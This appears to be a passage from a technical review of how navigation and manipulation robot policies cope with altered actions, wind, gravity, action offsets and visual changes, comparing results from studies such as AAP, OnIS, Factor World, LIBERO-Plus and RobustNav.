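Their agent has 16 actions, many more than RobustNav's. It can move 5, 15 or 25 cm, turn by any multiple of 30° (including 0°), or end the episode. In each training episode, all moves are off by the same random amount of up to 5 cm, and all turns by up to 15°. The test errors are larger:

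| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Error in every move | Between −5 and +5 cm | −10, −5, +5, +10, +20 or +40 cm |
| Error in every turn | Between −15° and +15° | ±15°, ±30°, ±45°, ±90°, ±135° or 180° |

Zeng and colleagues compared AAP with EmbCLIP and three methods designed for adaptation. The other methods did well with errors of 5 cm and 15°, reaching success rates of nearly 100% in PointNav and about 46% in ObjectNav, but their success fell sharply as the errors grew. AAP's success stayed roughly level except with the 40 cm error, where it began to fall.

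The turning test is less severe than it looks from the numbers. The training turns, each varied by up to 15° either way, cover the whole circle. If a command to turn 30° now turns the agent by 120°, another command had that effect in training, so AAP only has to infer which command now produces which turn.

Movement is different, because the training moves cover only 0 to 30 cm. With 40 cm added, the available moves range from 45 to 65 cm, all longer than any in training. Moves that long also make it harder to stop within 20 cm of a goal, so part of AAP's decline may come from the task itself. Overall, the results show that AAP can relearn a scrambled set of controls, but they give less reason to expect it to handle effects that were absent from training.

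In a second test, either all left turns or all right turns between 30° and 150° had no effect, and every move was 20 cm too long. AAP had never trained with disabled actions.

| Task and disabled turns | AAP success | EmbCLIP success | Disabled turns tried per episode, AAP | Disabled turns tried per episode, EmbCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, left | 96.0% | 11.8% | 27.8 | 93.9 |
| PointNav, right | 98.0% | 13.0% | 15.7 | 93.3 |
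| ObjectNav, left | 31.2% | 12.8% | 41.4 | 90.5 |
| ObjectNav, right | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.5 | 71.2 |

The difference in PointNav is far too large to be due to chance. The best of the other adaptive methods, which keeps updating its network during the episode, reached only 29.2%. Another adaptive method, RMA, which estimates the movement error from the last 16 states, did no better than EmbCLIP in PointNav.

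When Zeng and colleagues disabled left turns in PointNav, AAP avoided repeating any disabled action in only 12.5% of episodes, although they write that it quickly learns to avoid such actions. AAP succeeded because it eventually tried other actions, while EmbCLIP usually did not.

The test is also more forgiving than RobustNav's motor failure because the agent can still turn 180°, so two actions can replace any missing turn. For example, right turns of 180° and 150° leave the agent facing 30° to the left. A RobustNav agent needs eleven actions to do the same, and it has 300 per episode, while Zeng and colleagues allow 500. We therefore can't infer from AAP's 96% how it would do with RobustNav's four actions. EmbCLIP's failure is more striking because an easy workaround was always available.

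### Which parts of AAP matter, and what they cost

Zeng and colleagues repeated the PointNav test with each of AAP's two main parts removed. Success was poor when they replaced the new final layer with an ordinary one. When they instead replaced the summary of each action's effect with a fixed, learned label, success matched that of the full AAP at movement errors of 10 cm and turning errors of up to 30°, then fell as the errors grew.

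AAP therefore needs both parts for large changes, but the effect summaries add little for small ones. This agrees with the RobustNav results, in which ordinary feedback dealt with most modest errors.

AAP wastes time trying out its controls if they work normally. With turning errors of 15° or 30°, the other methods finished in fewer actions and had better SPL. In a speed test, AAP's PointNav episodes averaged about 117 actions, although the longest route needs only 39 ordinary steps. For a robot whose wheels rarely slip, an ordinary policy would be more efficient.

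AAP was also more robust than EmbCLIP in the simulator Habitat. Zeng and colleagues retrained both agents there on PointNav, in digital copies of real buildings, with the same training errors. They tested the agents with the same movement errors and with turning errors of up to 90°. AAP's success rate again stayed roughly constant, while EmbCLIP did poorly with the larger errors. Because both agents were retrained, this shows that the method works in a second simulator, but not that a policy trained in AI2-THOR would work in Habitat.

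A real robot also had to find an apple or a chair in one RoboTHOR apartment, with errors of −5, 0 or 10 cm added to its moves and 0° or ±60° added to its turns. AAP succeeded in 13 of 20 episodes (65%), compared with 6 of 20 (30%) for EmbCLIP trained with movement errors and 5 of 20 (25%) for EmbCLIP trained without them. Two equally good agents would differ by seven or more successes at most about 4% of the time, so AAP's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for other objects or apartments.

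### Later work on unexpected movement

*The One RING* (Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024), a later AI2-THOR project that shares several researchers with AAP, varies the robot's body instead of its commands. It trains a policy, RING, on a million random combinations of body size, cameras and pivot, the point around which the robot turns. Moves always cover 20 cm and turns are always 6° or 30°. On a real robot, separate control software has to carry out these movements.

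The pivot's position still affects how a turn moves the camera. If the camera is 25 cm from the pivot, a 30° turn also shifts it about 13 cm. RING had an average success rate of 72.1% on five simulated robots it was not trained on. A policy trained only on the Stretch robot succeeded in 82.0% of episodes on that robot but 27.0% on the four-legged Unitree A1, where RING reached 72.0%. The robots also differ in their cameras and size, so these figures do not isolate the effect of movement. They also do not show how RING would perform if its steps were shortened from 20 cm to 10 cm.

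*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tests unexpected movement more directly. In it, three vision-language-action models, which turn video and a written instruction into movements, controlled a robot that follows a walking person in Habitat. After each command, the simulator displaced the robot in one of three ways: a constant push in one direction, a slight rotation to one side with each forward step (veer), or gusts that average out to zero. At the highest level, these disturbances were about 9 cm or 4.3°, which is 48% of a standard 18.7 cm step or 9° turn.

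| Model | Normal success rate | Share of successes lost: constant push | Veer | Gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 66% | 54% | 36% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 47% | 7% | 19% |
| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 59% | 80% | 33% |

For every model, the constant push did more harm than gusts of the same size. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an error's persistence matters more than its magnitude, which fits how constant errors accumulate. The losses are much larger than with RobustNav's biased steps, plausibly because a PointNav goal doesn't move, while here the person keeps walking and a robot that spends time correcting its course falls behind. A policy that copes with altered steps on the way to a fixed point may therefore fail at a task with a moving target.

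The three models also differ in how they store earlier images. Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA keep the current image as an 8 × 8 grid of features but reduce each recent one to 2 × 2. When Zlotnikov and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the robot's real movement from two successive images, reducing the earlier image to 2 × 2 removed at least half of the information the networks could recover about small displacements. LightNav-0 processes its two latest images together at full detail, and it lost the least under all three disturbances. These results suggest that AAP's basic operation, comparing the images before and after an action, needs a detailed record of the earlier image, but they come from only three models, which differ in other ways too.

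Zlotnikov and colleagues also rotated the robot suddenly so that the person disappeared from view. At the largest rotation, the models lost 81% to 95% of their normal successes. The direction of the rotation was still detectable inside the models at the point where they choose an action, but it had almost no influence on which way they turned. A simple program that received the true direction and used only the movements available to each model found the person again significantly more often. The models could therefore have recovered with the controls they had, much as the RobustNav agent could have faced left by turning right.

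## Changes in wind and gravity during manipulation

Wind and gravity are settings in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Meta-World uses. Whether changing them makes a task harder depends on how Meta-World moves the robot arm and, for wind, on whether the simulated air has any density.

### How MuJoCo simulates gravity and wind

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* defines gravity as an acceleration, which is 9.81 m/s² straight down by default. At this setting, a 100 g block weighs 0.98 N.

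In MuJoCo, wind is a velocity that defaults to zero. The simulator subtracts it from the velocity of each body and uses the difference to calculate drag, lift and viscous forces. Drag and lift also depend on the density of the surrounding medium, and viscous forces depend on its viscosity. Density and viscosity both default to zero, which makes all of these forces zero, so setting the wind to 8 m/s has no effect unless the experimenter also raises at least one of them.

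MuJoCo's *Fluid forces* page gives the formulas. The simpler of its two models treats each body as a box, and for wind blowing straight at one side the drag is

drag = 2 × ρ × r₁ × r₂ × v²

Here ρ is the density of the medium, r₁ and r₂ are half the width and half the height of that side, and v is the speed of the wind relative to the body. For a 5 cm cube at rest in air, with a wind of 8 m/s, this gives

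2 × 1.2 × 0.025 × 0.025 × 8² = 0.096 N

The standard drag formula gives the same result with a drag coefficient of 1. The table shows how much the force on this cube depends on the medium.

| Medium | Density (kg/m³) | Viscosity (Pa·s) | Drag | Viscous force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo's default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Air | 1.2 | 0.00002 | 0.096 N | 0.00008 N |
| Water | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 80 N | 0.003 N |

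In air, the drag is about a tenth of the weight of a 100 g cube. If the friction coefficient between cube and table is 0.5, friction can resist up to 0.49 N, so the cube stays still until the wind speed reaches about 18 m/s. If only the viscosity were set and the density were left at zero, the wind would have almost no effect.

The model is also much simpler than real wind. The same wind acts everywhere and objects do not block it, so the wall in Meta-World's reach-wall task does not shelter the arm.

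### Why gravity should affect objects more than the arm

In Meta-World, a policy does not control the motors in the arm's joints. According to the Farama Foundation, the first three numbers of an action displace the hand through a "mocap" body, which is a marker that the program can place anywhere without applying a force. Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, hosts a modified copy of some older Meta-World code that contains the details:

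1. The program limits each of the three numbers to between −1 and 1.
2. It multiplies them by 1 cm and adds the result to the marker's position.
3. It keeps the marker inside a box-shaped region above the table.
4. A weld, which is a constraint connecting the hand to the marker, pulls the hand along while MuJoCo calculates the next five moments of the simulation.

The current version also uses hand displacements as actions and five simulation steps per action, according to EnvPool.

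The policy therefore never has to hold the arm up, because the weld supplies the force to do so. MuJoCo's constraints give way slightly, like stiff springs, so stronger gravity may lower the hand a little. The hand does not keep sinking, because the program calculates each new marker position from the previous one, not from the hand's actual position. A steady wind would likewise deflect the hand by a fixed and probably tiny distance. Even on a section of arm 10 cm wide and 30 cm long, air moving at 8 m/s exerts only about 1.2 N.

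Loose objects have no such support. To lift one, the gripper must squeeze hard enough for friction to carry its weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two fingers must press with at least 0.98 N to hold a 100 g block. Doubling gravity doubles this force. If the grip is too weak, the hand still rises, but the block slips out.

Weaker gravity can also cause failures, because it reduces the friction between an object and the table. With the same friction coefficient, a puck that leaves the hand at 0.5 m/s slides about 2.5 cm under normal gravity. It slides 25 cm when gravity is 1 m/s², and without gravity, friction doesn't stop it.

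Gravity should therefore matter more for lifting and pushing than for reaching. This prediction is based on the control code, not on measurements. Running Meta-World's reach and pick-and-place tasks under the same range of gravity would test it.

If the prediction is right, the ConPE experiments are a weak test of robustness to gravity, because none of their four tasks requires the arm to lift a loose object. Two tasks involve only reaching, one involves pressing a button, and one involves opening a door. The door has a vertical hinge, so stronger gravity does not make it much harder to swing.

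### The wind and gravity examples in ConPE

Choi and colleagues list ten example domains for Meta-World, with the length of the scripted expert's episode and its total reward in each. This table groups them by wind and gravity:

| Wind | Gravity | Image settings | Expert's steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary colours, camera position 1 or 2 | 48 | 315.48 |
| 0 | 1 | One changed colour setting, or camera position 3 | 48 | 315.48 |
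| 0 | 1 | Ordinary colours, camera position 2 | 41 | 252.86 |
| 0 | 9 | Ordinary colours, camera position 2 | 35 | 199.14 |
| 8 | 1 | Ordinary colours, camera position 2 | 56 | 387.49 |

The original table gives no units for gravity or wind. If gravity is in m/s², a value of 9 is close to normal and a value of 1 is weaker than on the Moon. If the values are multiples of normal gravity, 1 is normal and 9 is extreme. At the highest setting, a 100 g object would weigh 0.9 N in the first case and 8.8 N in the second. The wind value of 8 is plausibly in m/s, MuJoCo's usual unit, but the force of the wind is unknown because the description of the domains doesn't state the air density.

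In the table, the expert took more steps with wind and fewer with strong gravity, but this doesn't show that wind and gravity caused the differences, because the number of steps also varied when both stayed the same. With no wind and a gravity of 1, the expert took 41 steps with ordinary colours and 48 steps with any one colour setting changed. A scripted expert normally works from the positions of objects and not from the picture, so a change of colour should not add seven steps. Something else probably differed, such as the position of the goal.

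That unexplained difference is about as large as the apparent effects. The windy episode was 8 steps longer than the 48-step ones, and the episode with a gravity of 9 was 6 steps shorter than the 41-step one. These examples therefore can't isolate the effect of wind or gravity.

Across the examples, total reward is about 9 points higher for each additional step, so the longest episode has the highest total. The higher total in wind is therefore not a sign of better performance either.

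Five of the six windless episodes with gravity at 1 had the same length and the same reward, to two decimal places, as the two with gravity at 0. The exception was the unexplained 41-step episode. If the examples come from the reach task, which supplied the expert data for some of the ConPE experiments, this match fits the prediction that gravity hardly affects reaching. But the episodes would also match if the gravity setting had never taken effect. A researcher can rule out this error, for wind as well as gravity, by replaying the same commands from the same starting state at two settings and confirming that a loose object moves differently.

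Choi and colleagues do not report separate success rates for wind or gravity. ConPE's Meta-World scores are averages over domains that also differ in colour and camera position, so its lead over other methods could come entirely from handling the visual changes better.

### Adding an offset to the action

Another way to disturb the arm is to alter the policy's commands. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Imitation in a Non-Stationary Environment via Multi-Modal Skill*, add an offset wₜ to each action, so the next state follows from the sum:

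sₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ + wₜ)

wₜ = m + 0.25 × b × sin(ρₜ)

ρₜ = wₜ₋₁ + 0.75π × z

The constant m is the fixed part of the offset, b sets the size of the random part, and z is drawn anew at each step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If b is 0, the offset stays at m for the whole episode. It is unclear from the formula whether the offset also applies to the gripper.

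The random term in the formula for ρₜ has a standard deviation of 135°, which is so large that each new value of the sine is almost unrelated to the last. The disturbance therefore doesn't build up and die down like a gust, even though the formula includes the previous offset. The policy can learn m from experience, but it can't predict the varying part.

Shin and colleagues call the offset a kinematic parameter, not wind, and it does affect a Meta-World arm differently from wind. If each unit of action moves the marker by 1 cm, as in the older code, an offset of 0.3 moves it 3 mm at every step, even when the policy commands no movement. That code limits the marker to 20 cm either side of the centre. If the policy didn't correct for the offset, a hand starting in the middle would reach that limit after 67 actions, while episodes in the current version can last 500 actions.

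| Disturbance | Effect on the hand | Effect on a loose object |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger gravity | A small, fixed sag below the marker | It is heavier to lift and harder to slide |
| Steady wind in air | A small, fixed deflection | A weak push, often less than friction can resist |
| Constant action offset | A drift that grows with every action | None until the hand touches it |

An action offset is therefore closer to a badly calibrated controller. It also tests reaching more severely than wind or gravity do, because the weld does not resist it.

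### Why correcting the visible error is not enough

Navigation agents could correct for most altered steps with ordinary feedback, because they could stop once they reached the goal. In manipulation, a constant action offset keeps pushing the hand after it reaches its target.

Suppose a policy sets its action in proportion to the distance between the hand and the goal, with full speed at 10 cm or more. With an offset of +0.3, the hand stops 3 cm past the goal, where the policy's command of −0.3 cancels the offset. This error is small enough for Meta-World's reach task, which allows 5 cm, but not for button-press, which allows 2 cm. A policy that reacts more strongly to small distances would stop closer to the goal but still miss it slightly.

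To remove the error, the policy has to estimate the offset and subtract it. If it commanded a movement of 2 mm and the hand moved 5 mm, the offset is 0.3. Meta-World's standard observation leaves out the previous action, so the policy needs a record of its commands.

A single comparison is enough if the offset is constant and the hand follows the marker closely. If the offset also varies at random, the policy has to average over several steps. At the largest setting Shin and colleagues test, b = 2, the varying part has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging over three steps reduces the error in the estimate of m to about 0.20, and over ten steps to 0.11. A longer history would be a disadvantage if m changed during an episode, because old measurements would stay in the average longer.

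If the program limits only the policy's own command to 1, a hand moving against an offset of 0.45 covers at most 5.5 mm per action instead of 10 mm, even with a perfect estimate of the offset.

### How OnIS estimates the disturbance

Shin and colleagues built a method called OnIS to perform a new sequence of tasks after a single demonstration, while coping with an unknown offset. The demonstration can be a video or a written instruction. OnIS has four parts:

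1. A version of CLIP translates the demonstration into a list of skills, such as "push button" and "open door".
2. A small network decides when the current skill is complete and moves on to the next.
3. A dynamics encoder receives the last three pairs of states and actions and summarises the disturbance as one of 20 learned codes.
4. A policy receives the current state, the skill and the code, and chooses the action.

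The policy learns by copying an expert. Two further objectives train the dynamics encoder. One rewards it for giving similar codes to different parts of the same recording, which share the same offset. The other is to infer an action from the code and the states before and after the action. The hand's movement reflects the action plus the offset, so inferring the action requires the code to carry information about the offset.

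The tests use a modified Meta-World in which several objects share one table and the arm must complete one, two or four subtasks in the right order. While acting, the policy receives 140 numbers describing the positions of the arm and the objects instead of images. A scripted expert recorded 3,120 training episodes, covering 16 tasks with 13 constant offsets between −0.3 and 0.3. Shin and colleagues then tested the policies on 8 other tasks. In the tests with a changing offset, m ranged from −0.45 to 0.45 and b, which was 0 throughout training, ranged from 1 to 2.

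They compare OnIS with SPiRL, which learns short reusable movements, and BC-Z, which imitates from videos or instructions. One version of OnIS learned from descriptions of whole episodes, and the other also had labels for the separate subtasks in 24 episodes. These are the success rates after a video demonstration:

| Subtasks | Offset | SPiRL | BC-Z | OnIS, whole-episode labels | OnIS, subtask labels |
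|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 61.5% | 75.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| 1 | Changing, low level | 48.2% | 48.3% | 86.3% | 94.6% |
| 1 | Changing, high level | 39.1% | 37.6% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| 4 | Constant | 47.4% | 21.0% | 64.4% | 91.7% |
| 4 | Changing, low level | 27.3% | 14.4% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | Changing, high level | 15.5% | 11.1% | 49.8% | 70.2% |

With subtask labels, OnIS kept about 91% of its success on single subtasks at the high level, while BC-Z kept half. Small losses on each subtask compound over a long task. If each of four subtasks succeeded 90.5% of the time independently, the whole sequence would succeed 67% of the time, close to the 70.2% in the table.

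Most of the loss came between the constant offset and the low level of change. Variation may not be the only cause, because the changing offsets could also have a larger constant part than any in training. Differences of a few points may be due to chance. On tasks with two subtasks, OnIS with whole-episode labels did better with a low level of change (75.8%) than with a constant offset (67.5%).

BC-Z performed poorly even though its policy also received a history of states and actions. When given written instructions for a single subtask, it did about as well as OnIS with subtask labels at the low level of change (96.6% against 95.0%) but much worse at the high level (68.9% against 88.5%). A history of past actions makes it possible to estimate an offset, but training must also encourage the network to do so. However, the two methods differ in other ways, including how they represent the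 task.

Shin and colleagues tested OnIS without the training objective that groups parts of the same recording. On single subtasks, success stayed at 100% with a constant offset but fell from 88.5% to 72.6% at the high level of change. On four subtasks, it fell from 87.5% to 46.9% even with a constant offset, so the objective helps with more than changing disturbances.

### Constant and changing offsets compared

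Shin and colleagues also compare changing offsets with constant ones that were absent from training. They varied how far apart in a recording the two grouped parts could be:

| Parts of a recording grouped in training | New constant offset | Changing offset |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step apart | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| Exactly ten steps apart | 54.3% | 44.5% |
| Up to ten steps apart, at random | 55.0% | 63.3% |
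| Anywhere in the recording | 63.3% | 62.5% |

With the last method, which OnIS uses, the changing offset was no harder than the new constant one. Parts taken from anywhere in a recording may involve different objects and arm positions, and the offset is one of the few things they share. Grouping them should therefore make the encoder represent the lasting disturbance, the only part of the changing offset it can estimate reliably.

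The size of a constant offset matters too. In another test, m ranged from −0.6 to 0, so the largest offset was twice the largest in training. Given written instructions, OnIS with subtask labels succeeded in 94.8% of single subtasks and 60.6% of sequences of four, compared with 66.9% of sequences of four at the high level of change. These averages include offsets from the training range, so success with the largest offsets alone may have been lower.

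All of these tests give the policy exact positions. A policy that relies on a camera would have to detect movements of a few millimetres in its images to estimate the same offsets. This could be difficult for encoders that compress earlier images heavily, as Zlotnikov and colleagues found with small displacements in navigation.

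## Which changes hurt most, and how the agents fail

Moving the camera usually harms a camera-based manipulation policy much more than changing the lighting does. This is the most consistent result across studies. How harmful the other changes are relative to each other depends on the policy, the task and the size of each change.

### The ranking in Factor World and on a real robot

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of individual changes in Factor World and on a real one-armed robot with a camera in its head. The robot had to pick up one of six objects, such as a drinks can, from the top of a cabinet. Its policy had learned from over 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills. For each new condition, the robot made two attempts per object.

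| Change on the real robot | New versions tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractor objects | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 2 | 45.8% |

Each changed condition has only 24 or 36 trials, at 12 attempts per version. The large difference between the last two rows and the others is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order within each group is uncertain. The camera result, for example, has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

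Xie and colleagues covered the table and the wall behind it with the same patterned paper, so the pattern can't explain why the paper did much more harm on the table than on the wall. They suggest that the policy handled new backgrounds well because its training data contained many. In contrast, every demonstration had the same camera angle.

The simulated results were similar. New camera positions, object textures, table textures and table positions were harder than new backgrounds, lighting and distractors. The results mainly differed on backgrounds, which were harder than lighting and distractors in simulation but were the easiest change on the real robot. This fits the training-data explanation, since the simulated policies' training data lacked the extra variety of backgrounds in the real robot's data.

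More varied training reduced these effects. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100, with the same number of demonstrations, cut the largest generalisation gap for any factor from about 0.4 to below 0.1. Success rates in the changed environments also rose, so the gaps did not narrow merely because the policies got worse in training conditions.

### Rankings for other policies

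Choi and colleagues probably ran their one-factor test in AI2-THOR, because EmbCLIP's scores in that test are closer to its AI2-THOR results than to its Meta-World results. Camera position is the only factor they name.

| Factor | EmbCLIP | ConPE | ConPE's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF0 (camera position) | 71.6% | 78.1% | 6.5 |
| DF1 | 79.3% | 90.9% | 11.6 |
| DF2 | 83.5% | 93.2% | 9.7 |
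| DF3 | 92.3% | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| DF4 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2 |
| DF5 | 90.8% | 88.2% | −2.6 |
| DF6 | 62.0% | 68.7% | 6.7 |
| DF7 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| DF8 | 75.8% | 67.0% | −8.8 |
| DF9 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 1.3 |

The low scores for camera position agree with the results in Factor World. DF6 was the hardest for five of the six methods that Choi and colleagues compared, so it is probably hard for methods in general, not just for one encoder.

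ConPE did worse than EmbCLIP on DF5 and DF8. The scores don't include the spread between training runs, so the small difference on DF5 could easily be chance. ConPE's lead averages 2.9 points across the ten factors, much less than its 20.7-point lead in ObjectNav with unseen random combinations. Its advantage may be greater when several factors change together, or the random combinations may contain more extreme values.

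A larger comparison comes from Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark with 10,030 altered versions of simulated table-top tasks. The models in it turn images and a written instruction into arm movements. *RoboSeed* (2026) adds results for a model called ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) adds results for a model of the same name. None of the models in this table trained on the benchmark's altered scenes:

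| Model | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 10.4% | 38.7% | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| π0 | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

A new starting pose was the hardest of these four changes for π0 and the easiest for ΔWAM. Changing the camera hurt all five agents more than changing the lighting or background. ΔWAM did even worse (58.4%) when objects were moved or added.

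The effect of moving a camera also depends on which camera moves. In these tests, only the external camera moved, so a model with a second camera on the robot's wrist still received familiar close-up images. *RoboLab* (2026) varied the position of both cameras in another simulator. In successful episodes, the wrist camera was usually close to its normal position, while the external camera could move further. The same models succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes with new shadows, new light colours and 500-fold changes in brightness.

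The wrist camera helps explain why some models perform well when the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's image with a black one, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out both images.

A real robot showed an even larger difference between camera and lighting changes. When Shang and colleagues rotated its camera by about 13°, success over five tasks fell to 22% (11 of 50 trials), compared with 92% in dim light. The policy's three-dimensional input, a point cloud, did not protect it from the camera change. Yet the robot pushed a cylinder successfully slightly more often with the rotated camera (eight of ten trials) than in dim light (seven of ten), while it never succeeded at pressing a button with the rotated camera and always did in dim light.

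### Whether combined changes do extra harm

Factor World's measure for pairs compares two changes together with the worse one alone. It is harder to show that they do more harm than independent failures would. If s₀ is the normal success rate and s_A and s_B are the rates with one change each, independence predicts

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀

Chattopadhyay and colleagues combined visual corruptions with altered movement. This table compares their results for colour-only PointNav with that prediction:

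| Visual corruption | Alone | With random motion bias | Predicted | With sideways drift | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 67.42% | 62.69% | 64.6% | 64.42% | 65.3% |
| Spatter | 33.58% | 33.30% | 32.2% | 32.94% | 32.5% |
| Defocus blur | 75.89% | 76.52% | 72.7% | 74.25% | 73.5% |

These results give no clear sign that combined changes hurt more than they would if their effects were independent. Each rate has a random error of about 1.4 points, and four of the six combinations did slightly better than independence predicts. The largest shortfall, for speckle noise with random bias, almost disappears when averaged over three evaluation runs (64.4%, against a predicted 64.5%).

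But the test is weak, because random bias and drift do little harm on their own. Combining two severe changes, such as spatter and a disabled turn, would be more informative. Two visual corruptions can compound, as the cracked lens and motion blur did.

LoCoBot movement noise mainly lengthened the agent's routes, as it did in the tests with clean images. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues added it to the worst defocus blur, PointNav success rose slightly, from 75.8% to 79.3%, but SPL fell from 53.5 to 42.3.

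In manipulation, Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes were about as hard as the worse change alone. On the real robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% with a new texture and background, and 50.0% with a new texture and distractors. If the changes had independent effects, success with the two pairs would be about 51% and 46%. These differences are too small to detect with a few dozen trials, so the robot results are consistent both with independent effects and with a pair being only as hard as its worse change.

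In Factor World, 16 of the 21 pairs of factors had success rates within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone. Of the other five, two were easier than the harder factor alone (distractors with new object textures, and distractors with new lighting), so at most three were clearly worse. This result does not rule out independent effects for mild changes. If new lighting alone removes 4% of successes and acts independently, adding it to another change will remove about 4% more, which is within the 6% band.

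Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs drawn from six kinds of change and ran 2,000 trials for each condition. They measured a covariance that is negative exactly when the success rate with both changes is lower than independence predicts, and it was consistently negative. For example, if a model succeeds in 97% of normal episodes, 60% with a moved camera and 37% with a new starting pose, independence predicts 23% with both changes. A negative covariance means that the true rate is below 23%.

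Training may explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in environments where all the factors varied together, so the training included combinations of changes. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on ordinary scenes, and some of the changes it was tested on were much larger. One change may then use up the margin of error the policy needs to handle another. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

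### Why image classification is a poor guide

A corruption can affect image classification and navigation very differently, as the spatter results showed. This table compares the two effects for all seven visual corruptions that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested. The classification results are for ResNet-18 on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Corruption | Photographs classified correctly | PointNav success | ObjectNav success |
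|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | 98.82% | 31.05% |
| Cracked lens | 57.71% | 82.07% | 7.21% |
| Narrow field of view | 45.44% | 42.49% | 9.77% |
| Low light | 35.76% | 94.36% | 10.78% |
| Spatter | 19.73% | 33.58% | 6.76% |
| Motion blur | 10.11% | 95.72% | 10.59% |
| Defocus blur | 9.39% | 75.89% | 5.02% |
| Speckle noise | 7.79% | 67.42% | 9.04% |

Speckle noise almost disables the classifier, which still succeeds in nearly half of cases with a narrow field of view. Yet the narrow field of view harms PointNav more than speckle noise does. Across the seven corruptions, the rank correlation between classification and PointNav success is 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. For ObjectNav, which requires recognition, it is still only about 0.2. Seven corruptions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but these results rule out substituting classification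 scores for navigation tests.

Classification accuracy can also be misleading when comparing encoders. *SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation agent built from spiking networks, whose units accumulate input and emit a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Its encoder classified 31.3% of corrupted photographs correctly, compared with 34.4% for the ordinary encoder. Yet under RobustNav's seven visual corruptions, the spiking agent succeeded in an average of 13.7% of ObjectNav episodes, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary agent.

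Part of this gain came from the policy network, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues also replaced. Replacing only the encoder raised success from 8.5% to 9.6%, and replacing only the policy network raised it to 10.2%. The encoder that was worse at classification was therefore slightly better for navigation, but the difference is so small that it might disappear if training were repeated.

A navigation agent needs less fine detail than a classifier, gets many images of the same place, and can correct early mistakes.

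### What the agents do when they fail

Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied how agents behaved under defocus blur, speckle noise, sideways drift, and drift combined with either blur or noise. The agents collided with walls and furniture more often than normal. Adding drift to blur or noise increased collisions further, probably because the agents' movements no longer matched those they had learned to expect.

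The agents also ended their episodes farther from the target. Stopping in the wrong place was only part of the reason, because their closest approach during the episode was also farther away. Blur and noise had this effect even when every movement worked normally.

Stopping was a serious problem only in ObjectNav, where the agents have no position sensor. They ended some episodes before the target was in range, and in others they reached it but kept going.

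To measure how much these errors matter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the ObjectNav agent a perfect stopping rule, which ended the episode as soon as the target was in range and in view:

| Condition | Agent's own stopping | Perfect stopping | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.05% | 38.17% | 7.12 |
| Sideways drift | 29.68% | 37.44% | 7.76 |
| Defocus blur and drift | 4.57% | 18.45% | 13.88 |

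Under blur and drift, perfect stopping would quadruple the number of successes. Blur and drift lower the success rate by 26 points when the agent decides when to stop, and would still lower it by about 20 points with perfect stopping. Stopping errors therefore account for only about a quarter of the drop, and most of the rest comes from agents that never get close enough with the target in view. A better stopping mechanism would probably gain less than perfect stopping, which also counts it as a success when an agent passes the target without recognising it.

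Manipulation policies often fail by repeating movements that worked in training. Fei and colleagues found that several models did almost as well when irrelevant objects were on the table, but much worse when the target object was in a different place. This suggests that the models had learned the object's usual location rather than how to find it.

The models also tended to ignore instructions. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the models usually carried out the original task. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction, so its small drop in success with reworded instructions doesn't show that it understood them. A policy can appear robust to changes in an input because it does not use that input.

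### Why no ranking is universal

The order of two changes can reverse when one of them becomes more severe. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' PointNav tests, the cracked lens does more harm than moderate blur or noise but less than severe blur or noise:

| Corruption | Success at severity 3 | Success at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 94.6% | 75.8% |
| Speckle noise | 89.2% | 66.7% |
| Cracked lens (one level only) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

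Both rankings are correct for the severities tested, but they don't show whether cracked lenses are worse than blurred images in general, because there is no natural way to decide how much blur is as severe as one crack.

The same problem affects Factor World, where lighting strength varied between 0.2 and 0.8 on the simulator's scale and the camera moved by up to 2.5 cm in the main comparison. The gap roughly doubled as Xie and colleagues widened the camera's range to 5 and then 7.5 cm. With a small enough range, the camera would presumably have been one of the easiest factors.

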